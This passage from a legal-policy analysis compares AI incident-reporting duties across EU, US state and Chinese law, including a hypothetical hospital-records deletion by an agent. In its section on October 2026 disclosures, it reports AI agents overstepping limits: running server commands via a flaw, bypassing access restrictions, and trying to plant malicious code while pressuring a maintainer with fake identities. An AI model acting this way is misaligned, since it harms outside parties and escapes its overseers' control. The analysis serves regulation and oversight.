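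Under the Code, the first report covers the harm, the chain of events, the model and the provider's response, and an analysis of the root cause can follow. Signatories update an unresolved case at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the records for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A provider that has not signed the Code still has to report, but its only deadline is "without undue delay".

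### What a model provider can see

The Code requires signatories to monitor a model inside the AI systems that they sell or use themselves. It does not require equivalent monitoring inside other companies' products.

If a small company's agent calls the model through the developer's API, the developer can in principle see everything the agent sends, including the system prompt, the conversation, the list of tools and any results the scaffold passes back. The developer can also read the model's hidden reasoning, which customers often cannot.

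The developer would therefore see the model output a command to delete files, but not whether the scaffold blocked the command or what the command did, unless a later request included the result. It might also be unable to tell a live database from a test copy. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer keeps no logs. If a cloud host runs the model, the developer may see no requests at all.

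Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see what happens when people run the model on their own computers, so it has to rely on public sources and on people who contact it. The Code expects signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and companies that build on the model about any direct channels for reporting problems.

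The Code's definition of monitoring after release is weak for open-weight models because monitoring ends when the developer stops making the model available. A developer could remove the official download and stop monitoring while thousands of copies remained in use. The duty to report incidents covers the model's "entire" lifecycle, so it would arguably continue, but by then the developer would have little chance of hearing about incidents.

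### California and New York

SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to California's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning that it had happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had. Incidents were events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, the escape of its weights or a critical failure of safety controls. Developers would therefore have had to report some warning signs before anyone was hurt.

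SB 53 is narrower. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

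Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm. The second applies only if SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk is met. If a model wiped out a company's data, discriminated against thousands of applicants or broke into a bank, the incident would usually not fit any of the four kinds.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must state whether it involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every frontier developer has these duties, but the state can fine only the large ones. Members of the public can also report incidents, but companies that build products on a model, host it or use it have no duty to do so.

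New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a 24-hour deadline when danger is imminent, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Like California's SB 53, the act places duties only on frontier developers, and its amended text largely follows SB 53 on which incidents count. CSIS found that Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, and a pending Massachusetts bill have the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines as SB 53. It concludes that the EU covers a wider range of incidents but gives companies more time than most of the US bills do.

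Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a general standard for monitoring a released model. Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company promises continuous monitoring in its framework, California can enforce that promise.

### China's rules on content and networks

China's rules on generative AI require continuous checks, mainly of content. The deep synthesis provisions require service providers to review what users enter and what the service generates. The Interim Measures require providers to stop, correct and report illegal content, but set no deadline in hours or days. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must also warn the user or restrict the account, keep a record and report the violation.

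China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and the deep synthesis provisions also require service providers to keep logs. These logs could help an investigator reconstruct what an AI agent did, though lawmakers wrote the rules with hacking and illegal content in mind.

If an agent deletes the wrong files, the duty to report it comes from the rules on cybersecurity incidents, because the agent hasn't produced illegal content. These rules, in force since November 2025, cover damage to networks and data from software defects and human error as well as attacks. An ordinary network operator has at most four hours to report a severe enough incident to the provincial internet regulator. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than any in the EU's AI Act or the US state laws, but they apply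 to the network's operator rather than whoever trained the model.

### An agent deletes a hospital's records

Suppose a small company sells hospitals an agent that manages their records. The agent runs on a large developer's model, which exceeds the compute thresholds in both the EU and the US, and the developer has signed the Code. At 9:00 on a Monday, an employee asks the agent to remove duplicate patient files. The agent deletes the whole archive, and the backup is unusable. Surgeons postpone operations, and some patients stay in hospital longer.

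In the EU, the hospital has the earliest deadlines, which come from other laws. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday. The loss of patient data is also a personal data breach under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so the hospital must also tell the data protection authority by 9:00 on Thursday.

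The small company's duty under the AI Act depends on what its agent is for. An agent that only tidies files is probably not high-risk, so Article 73 would not apply. If the company also intended the agent to rank emergency patients by urgency, it would be high-risk once the high-risk rules apply. The company would then have two days to report the incident, because the Commission's draft guidance counts the loss of patient data that nobody can reliably restore as an irreversible disruption. If the agent were a medical device, the AI Act would require the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights rules, because medical device law has its own reporting system.

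The model's developer has to report whether or not the agent is high-risk. It may therefore be the only company with a duty to report under the AI Act, although it is the furthest removed from the hospital. But if the agent is not high-risk, the AI Act does not require the hospital or the small company to tell the developer what happened. If the small company emails the developer the following Monday, the developer's two days to report end that Wednesday.

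If the hospital restored the archive from a working backup in three days, the disruption would not be irreversible, and the EU deadlines would change. According to the draft guidance, a provider still unsure after two days should send an initial report anyway. The guidance treats a longer hospital stay as serious harm to health, so the 15-day deadline could still apply.

In California, SB 53 would require the developer to report only if a patient suffered bodily injury and the deletion counted as a loss of control, a term the law does not define. The developer could argue that an agent that misunderstands an instruction is still under control. In China, the hospital would report the incident, and the Personal Information Protection Law would also require it to immediately notify the authorities of the lost data.

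| Law | Who reports | To whom, and by when | What the report depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 and GDPR | Hospital | Cybersecurity authority in 24 and 72 hours, data protection authority in 72 hours | The disruption and data loss, whichever component caused them |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Small company, if the agent is high-risk | National market surveillance authority in 2 days | A reasonable likelihood that the agent caused the disruption |
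| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Model developer | AI Office, 2 days after learning of the model's involvement | A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the disruption |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Model developer | Attorney General in 72 hours | Evidence that the incident increased the risk of critical harm |
| SB 53 | Model developer, if at all | Office of Emergency Services in 15 days | A loss of control that caused death or injury |
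| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Model developer, if at all | New York's regulator in 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Hospital | Provincial internet regulator in 4 hours, or the authorities for critical infrastructure in 1 hour | The severity of the incident, whichever component caused it |

### Which component caused it?

The hospital's records may have been lost for several reasons at once. The model chose the wrong command. The small company's scaffold let the command run without asking for confirmation. The hospital gave the agent permission to delete the archive and did not test its backup.

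Under the draft guidance, an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have occurred, or would have been less likely, without it. Fixing any one of the faults described above could have prevented the loss, so each is a cause. This is a sensible test for deciding whether to report, since authorities need early warnings more than they need a verdict. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the test does not help an authority decide which company should fix its product.

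The draft guidance adds an exception for incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. This exception is harder to defend, and Article 73 itself does not contain it. The small company could decline to report by saying that the hospital ignored its instructions when it gave the agent such wide permissions. A company with an interest in the outcome would then be deciding a disputed fact before anyone else had investigated it.

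To separate the causes, an investigator could restore a copy of the hospital's system and replay the request, changing one part at a time. The same model could run with a confirmation step, for example, or a different model could run in the same scaffold. This takes many repetitions, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the model makes the fatal choice with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

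1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an error occurs once in 1,000 runs, an investigator would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 replays, and would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance. A few replays without the error would therefore be weak evidence that the model was not at fault.

A replay also needs evidence held by different organisations. The developer has the model version and perhaps the requests, the small company has the system prompt and permission rules, and the hospital has the database logs. According to the Code, such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of an incident. *Regulating AI Agents* calls the wider difficulty the "many hands problem" and argues that duties based on provider disclosure do not solve it.

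Article 73 protects some of this evidence. The provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The draft guidance gives changes to log files as an example. This rule does not apply to a separate company that developed the model, so that company could retire the relevant model version in the meantime.

The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and the Digital Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this rule. The agreement could require the developer to keep its logs and the old model version for an investigation. If the hospital's agent only tidies files and is not high-risk, the rule would not apply, and the small company would have to negotiate those terms on its own.

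## Do the rules reach models used only inside the company?

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models that a developer uses only in-house, and New York's RAISE Act will probably do the same from January 2027. EU law covers some internal uses, but whether it covers a model that its developer never releases is unsettled. China's rules on generative AI exclude models that the public cannot use. In October 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published details of AI agents that had exceeded their limits during tests and internal work. No law in force clearly required anyone to report these events as incidents, mainly because investigators found no serious harm.

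### Why the trigger matters

A developer deploys a model internally when it lets only its own staff use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

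Two months is long enough to matter because developers use these models to build their successors. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made training more efficient for the Gemini models it runs on. OpenAI set goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A flawed model could therefore write code for its successor, or help to check it, before anyone outside the company had tested either model.

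An in-house coding agent can also be riskier than the same agent sold to customers, because the company may give it access to training code, servers and model weights. If a law's duties begin at release, it doesn't require the company to tell outsiders that this agent exists, however well the law defines "model".

### Two triggers in EU law

The AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market" from "putting into service". A company places a system or GPAI model on the market when it first makes that system or model available on the EU market. This includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its own coding agent to engineers in its Paris office has therefore put a system into service, even if no customer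 sees it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) interprets "putting into service" as the Act's term for internal deployment, and applies it to GPAI models as well as systems. But Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, uses that phrase only for systems, and for GPAI models mentions only "placing on the market". The duties to test for dangerous capabilities, protect weights and report incidents to the AI Office apply to models rather than systems, so they cover internal use only if it can count as placing the model on the market.

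### The case for covering unreleased models

Pistillo's best argument relies on recital 97. Its rule on developers that build their own model into their own system applies even if they only put the system into service. The engineers in Paris need tools, permissions and an interface, so they are using a system. Once they start using it, the duties for the model apply too. Only a model that nobody has built into a system would stay outside the Act, and such a model has few practical uses.

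Another argument for covering internal models rests on the Act's purpose. If internal GPAI models were exempt along with the systems built on them, the Act would cover a company's narrower internal AI but not its most capable AI.

A broader argument is that any business use in the EU, including the developer's own, counts as market placement. Pistillo concedes that this would remove most of the difference between the two triggers. The commentary supports the argument with an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model "used for internal processes". But it leaves out the Commission's condition that such use counts as market placement only if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect people's rights in the EU.

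### The case against

Recital 97 similarly says the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its model only in internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service it offers others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption applies even if the developer has built the model into a system. The exemption is the main obstacle to the argument from integration, but Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote.

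Another obstacle is the exclusion in Article 3(63) for research models "before they are placed on the market". A developer that never releases its model could argue that this period never ends. The recital's "sole purpose" wording weakens that argument if the company also uses the model for everyday programming.

Two further exclusions cover research more generally. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for "scientific research and development".

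Pistillo interprets the scientific exemption narrowly, by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats small-scale experiments under controlled conditions differently from product development. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that helps a company use its chips more efficiently. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Pure science can be enormous in scale, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and research findings often end up in products. Few frontier models would qualify anyway, because developers rarely train them for science alone.

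Most cases therefore depend on the condition about internal processes. A model that maintains the servers behind a public chatbot is essential to a service, and one that screens job applicants in Europe affects their rights. A model that drafts internal presentations probably isn't essential to a service and probably doesn't affect anyone's rights.

The hardest case is a model that helps to build the next commercial model. A developer could argue that "providing" a product means running the current one, not developing its successor. It could also argue that its staff could do the work without the model, but this becomes less plausible as AI agents write more of the code. The legal argument for covering such models therefore gets stronger as the business relies more on using them internally.

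The recital and the guidelines cannot settle this because they are not binding. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the institute's director, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most important provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable interpretation. Whether the rules cover unreleased models is a good example.

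### What developers must do before an EU release

The rules are clearer for a model the developer intends to release in the EU. The developer's duties to assess risks and notify the Commission can begin before training ends. Signatories to the Code of Practice must judge the risks acceptable before they continue developing or using the model, as well as before they release it.

The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the AI Office may receive this report only around the time of release, after months of internal use.

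The European Commission's broad view of what counts as one model narrows the gap further. If a developer releases one version and keeps a stronger version from the same pre-training run for its staff, the Commission regards both as the same model, so the developer's duties also cover the internal version.

This reasoning does not cover a model that the developer trains in a separate pre-training run and never releases. Such models can cause trouble outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an internal research model was among those involved in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. If Anthropic used that model only for research, the company would have a strong argument that the Act's duties did not apply to the model.

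### Internal use under US state laws

SB 53 avoids this problem because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

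This means that the state should receive some information about an in-house coding agent even if the company never sells it. The regular schedule also suits internal models, which can change continuously without a formal release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that fixed compliance criteria work poorly for such models.

The same paper also argues that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves what internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. This criticism is harder to answer, because California depends on the company for this information and receives only a summary. Developers can submit the summaries confidentially, and SB 53 exempts such material from the state's public records law, so outside researchers cannot check it either.

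Staff may therefore be the only independent source of information. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A contractor who tests an internal model may know as much about its failures as an employee does.

SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to assess a covered model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, such as letting engineers use it as a coding agent. The state could therefore have held a company to a safety standard before internal use began, whereas SB 53 relies on the company's own framework. A company might still have delayed the assessment by calling early internal use "evaluation".

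New York's amended RAISE Act also applies to unreleased frontier models if they are developed or operated in the state. Its text largely follows SB 53, which suggests that it imposes similar duties for internal use. But a developer that trained a model in California and let only its staff there use it could argue that New York's law did not cover the model.

### Internal use in China

China's Interim Measures have the clearest exclusion, because they do not apply to in-house use. General laws on data and network security still apply, but they do not require a company to assess what its model can do.

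### The events disclosed in October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic described several kinds of unintended action that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. These included running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and working around access restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). US government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act designates those bodies to receive incident reports. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

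The other case happened at AISI, which had disclosed it in August and published a further investigation on 23 October. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

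Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth involved an OpenAI model. The nine were 21% of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

### Which laws required a report?

In the EU, the answer depends first on whether the developer had already placed the model on the market. If so, the developer's duties as a provider would continue during internal use and outside testing. AISI points out that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. This would be a weak defence under the Commission's approach, because switching off a separate filter changes the system without changing the model's weights.

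A provider would still have to report only serious incidents. The commands that Claude ran on an outside server come closest to the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but Anthropic assessed their impact as minimal, which suggests that the breach was not serious. The AI Office could ask for the evidence behind that assessment. The attempted attack in AISI's test failed, so it probably did not meet the definition either. A signatory could still have to update its report on the model if the attempt gave it reason to doubt its earlier conclusions about risk.

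SB 53 covers internal use, but only one of its incident categories does not require harm. That category covers a model that dangerously deceives its developer to get around controls. In AISI's test, the agent deceived a software maintainer, who was not its developer. Nothing in Anthropic's description of the website cases clearly fits the category either. Anthropic might still have to mention those cases in a regular summary if it considered them in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. That duty fits AISI's test less well, because the test was not internal use by the developer.

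SB 1047 would have been more likely to require reports, because it covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm even if no harm followed. A persistent, unrequested attempt to compromise public software is a strong candidate for such an event. The website cases are weaker candidates, because Anthropic considered them much less severe than its July incidents.

| Law | What brings an internal model within the law | Claude's actions on websites | AISI's July test |
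|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Market placement, including some internal uses | Probably no incident report | Probably no incident report, but perhaps an updated model report |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, then use beyond training and evaluation | Possibly a report | Probably a report |
| SB 53 | Training above the compute threshold | No incident report on the known facts, but perhaps part of a regular summary | No incident report on the known facts |
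| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Development, deployment or operation in New York | Not yet in force, but probably the same as SB 53 | Not yet in force, but probably the same as SB 53 |
| China's Interim Measures, if they had applied | A service offered to the public | No report | No report |

All of these duties fall on developers or service providers, so AISI, which ran the July test and first noticed the problem, would not have had to report it under any of these laws. A private evaluator that found the same behaviour in an unreleased model would not have to report it either, and the developer's duty to report might not begin until it learned of the incident.

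## Which duties do AI agents escape?

None of the laws compared here exempts AI agents, and none has a binding category for them. EU law applies to an agent through the model it runs on and the uses its provider intends. California's SB 53 applies only to the company that trained the model, and China's rules apply to whoever offers the agent to the public. A company can therefore make an agent more capable by adding tools, memory or a second model, often without anyone having to test, secure or monitor the combination. The gap is widest for general-purpose agents that small companies build on other companies' models.

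### How the EU classifies an agent

The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues think the omission was deliberate. Legislators defined an AI system by what it does, so they would not have to revise the law whenever designs changed.

Some members of the European Parliament doubted that this was enough. One asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents and whether it planned a strategy for them, according to MLex's *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, had given some initial views by November 2025. The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky then asked for clarification and warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). In April 2026, Virkkunen said the Act covers agents "mainly"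 through its rules on general-purpose AI systems, along with its transparency rules for generative AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

In its 2026 FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission concludes that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although it calls its views on agents "only preliminary". It reasons that an agent typically contains at least one GPAI model, and that an agent is also an AI system because it usually has an interface, which recital 97 treats as a component of a system.

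The Act's text supports the Commission on this point. Its list of outputs begins with "such as" and includes decisions, so a request to delete a file can count as an output. The scaffold that carries out the request is also part of the system.

But classifying agents as AI systems, as Virkkunen's answer does, brings few duties by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most of the Act's duties on systems apply only if the system is high-risk. For other agents, the main requirements are the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, and the transparency rules that took effect in August 2026. The paper argues that the problem is "regulatory fit" more than scope. It says the Act wrongly assumes that a risk comes from one identifiable product, that a company can assess it at a fixed time, and that the responsible companies are known in advance.

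Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the framework. They say an agent built on another company's model creates "two distinct regulatory objects", the model and the system. They also say the AI Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle. They advise providers to spend less time classifying an agent's architecture and more on listing its external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is good practical advice, because those actions can also trigger other EU laws, such as the GDPR. But a complete list does not create a duty under the AI Act if the agent's uses are not high-risk.

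Osmond and Jego go further than Gardhouse and colleagues. They argue that the division between providers and deployers breaks down when a business takes an open-weight model, runs it in a control loop and connects it to a live database. This overstates the problem, because a business that builds such an agent for its own use has put a system into service and is therefore probably both the provider and the deployer. Osmond and Jego are more persuasive in arguing that prompts, permissions and orchestration code determine what an agent can do, but legal definitions omit them.

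The EU may still produce specific advice on agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, discussed agents as a possible topic for future work.

### The same agent in the US and China

SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" with the OECD's wording for a system, so an agent could count as a model under a literal reading of the California law. This makes no practical difference, because the law's duties fall on the company that trained the frontier model inside the agent, not on a company that only writes the scaffold around it. New York's amended RAISE Act will probably classify agents the same way.

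Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in this approach, because lawmakers who regulate developers do not have to predict how people will use an agent. They also warn that it may not cover highly capable agents from smaller companies.

In China, the company that offers an agent to the public counts as its provider, and the government's May 2026 policy document on agents does not change that. China's rules, which mainly concern content, can therefore apply to a small company that EU and California law would largely not cover.

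### High-risk only for certain uses

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Nannini and colleagues observe that most agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools, yet have very different legal positions. Some of their examples show how much depends on use:

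| Agent | Typical actions | Is it high-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs and ranks candidates | Yes |
| Customer service | Answers questions and processes refunds | If it is part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Finance | Checks invoices and triggers payments | If it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Not for these tasks alone |

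A general office agent could do all of this work. Its provider has to classify it before release, when nobody knows which tasks customers will choose. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study came before legislators agreed on the final Act, so the proportion may be different now. But some uses remain hard to classify. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains employees at work falls under the rules for vocational training institutions.

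The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for the provider of a general agent to avoid the high-risk category. If the provider presents the agent as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The provider would have to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

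Under this reading, a start-up that advertises an agent "for every office task" has a high-risk system even if no customer uses it to hire anyone. This is the best reply to the claim that general agents escape the high-risk rules. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a court might decide that the Commission cannot infer an intention to support recruitment from a general slogan.

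A provider that consistently excludes recruitment from its agent's intended purpose can still keep the agent out of the high-risk category, even if it expects some customers to ignore the restriction. The Act separates intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is by definition outside that purpose.

In the draft's part on Annex III, the European Commission also treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing a recruitment product into one agent that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that drafts the shortlist. The Commission expressly applies this to agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural function can remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not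 materially influence the decision.

Requiring human approval does not take an agent out of the high-risk category, because it does not change what the agent is for. At most, it can help the provider show that the agent's task is narrow or preparatory, which is one of the grounds for an exemption.

The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. Secure Privacy reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so.

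### When a customer changes the purpose

A customer that starts using a general agent for an excluded high-risk purpose can become its provider under Article 25 of the Act. The customer then takes on the duties to manage risks, test the system and monitor it. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

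That duty to help does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. The same restriction can keep the agent out of the high-risk category and release its original provider from helping. The customer would have all the duties of a provider but might lack the information to fulfil them. This may be intentional, since a customer that can't comply has a strong reason to choose a product designed for the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility.

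### Capability added after training

Giving a model tools, memory or a larger inference budget does not increase its training compute, so it cannot push the model over the EU or US thresholds. Yet *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2026) argues that the same model can carry different risks in different scaffolds. A company could build an unusually effective agent around a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the AI Act would still not presume that the model had systemic risk.

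In the EU, the Commission can respond by designating the model as one with systemic risk. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model's level of autonomy and use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. Providers of models already in this category also have to consider how their models behave as agents. The gap in oversight is therefore fairly small for frontier models.

For models below the threshold, the remedy is designation, which depends on the AI Office noticing what someone has built. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the office has enough experts. They report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units with many other tasks, while the evaluator METR had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on frontier models. Designation also places the new duties on the model's developer, even if the worrying capability appears only in another company's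 scaffold.

SB 53 gives California no power to designate a model below 10^26 FLOP. China has no compute threshold, so it avoids this gap, but adding tools to a filed model there does not trigger a test of what the agent can now do.

### Fine-tuning below the threshold

Under the EU's guidelines, a company can fine-tune a model without becoming its provider if it uses less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. SB 53 likewise doesn't cover companies that fine-tune a frontier model without using frontier-scale compute.

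The one-third criterion determines only who provides the *model*. A company that sells a fine-tuned agent under its own name is the provider of a *system*, however little compute it used. If the agent is high-risk, the company must ensure that the product it sells, including any adapter, has the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity required by Article 15 of the Act.

Compute is also irrelevant when someone modifies a high-risk system already on the market. The test is whether the modification is substantial, which depends on how it affects compliance and whether it was foreseen in the original assessment. A small adapter that makes a recruitment agent unreliable could count as substantial.

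The EU AI Act's high-risk category does not cover most dangerous capabilities. Annex III does not list attacking computer networks, so fine-tuning an agent to find and exploit software flaws does not make it high-risk. The company that fine-tuned it would not have to evaluate it, and the original developer might never learn that it existed. Filing the modified model in China would not close this gap, because the tests for filing focus on content.

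### Products that use several models

Many products route each request to one of several models, for example to save money on simple tasks. The compute thresholds apply to each model separately. Suppose an agent uses two models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP:

2 × (6 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two models' combined compute exceeds the EU's threshold, but neither model exceeds it alone. The Commission would add up the compute if the company merged the two sets of weights into one model, but a router leaves the weights separate, so it counts each model separately. SB 53 has the same gap at its higher threshold.

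Combining models can affect safety. Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an experiment with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together, the models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to the interaction between them. However, the original paper, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, appears from its title to have studied deliberate misuse. The result is therefore better evidence that a combination needs its own test than that ordinary routing between models is dangerous.

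Routing does not remove the duties that already apply to each model. If one of the models has systemic risk, its developer must still evaluate it. The Commission's draft guidelines would also treat the combination as one system if it served a high-risk purpose. If the combination has no such purpose, the Act does not require anyone to test it. Its provider can replace one of the models overnight without having to assess the combination again.

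### Suppliers of tools

An agent relies on other companies to act, such as a payment company that lets it make payments or a supplier that connects it to a calendar. Gardhouse and colleagues say these suppliers may pose the "thorniest" problem of shared responsibility, because they are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The Commission's draft guidelines confirm that ordinary software does not meet the definition of an AI system.

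For high-risk systems, the Act relies on a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers to secure information and technical cooperation. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will produce enough of either. The Act does not require such an agreement for agents that are not high-risk.

It makes sense not to impose these duties on most tool suppliers, because the company behind a calendar app, for example, can't foresee every agent that might connect to it. The agent's provider chooses the connection and the customer grants the permissions, but those two companies may not have any relevant duties either.

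If the tool is itself an AI system, such as a speech recogniser, its supplier is a system provider, but it too has few duties unless the system is high-risk. Data protection law applies if the supplier handles personal data. In China, the supplier of an image generator could count as a technical supporter, but the calendar's supplier probably would not. SB 53 places no duties on tool suppliers.

### Behaviour that drifts after release

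An agent that stores notes can behave differently over time while its weights stay the same. For example, a recruitment agent that records which applicants managers hired might gradually begin to favour graduates of two universities. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance and the initial assessment did not foresee it. Nugteren objects that this definition treats changes as separate events, although an agent may adapt continuously.

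It is also hard to say who made the change. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, but here the managers only used the agent as intended. The original provider could also argue that it had foreseen the change, because it had always planned for the agent to take notes.

A provider that plans for an agent's memory is still responsible for its effects, however. A high-risk system has to perform consistently throughout its life, and its provider has to monitor whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider of the recruitment agent would therefore have to look for the new bias and correct it, whether or not the change counted as a modification. The law covers drift in high-risk agents, but the provider cannot comply if nobody can trace the drift, as Nannini and colleagues warn.

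Companies have little official guidance on how much drift is acceptable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. *Regulating AI Agents* says the Code of Practice gives model providers the same presumption, but the Parliament's researchers say only harmonised standards can provide it.

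The Act does not require anyone to monitor an ordinary office agent for drift. The model's developer may have to monitor the model, but the agent's stored notes belong to one customer's system, and the developer may never see them. Under SB 53, the notes do not trigger a new transparency report, because they do not change the model. China's rules on illegal content would not cover a gradual change in how an agent sorts invoices.

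### Agents with different owners

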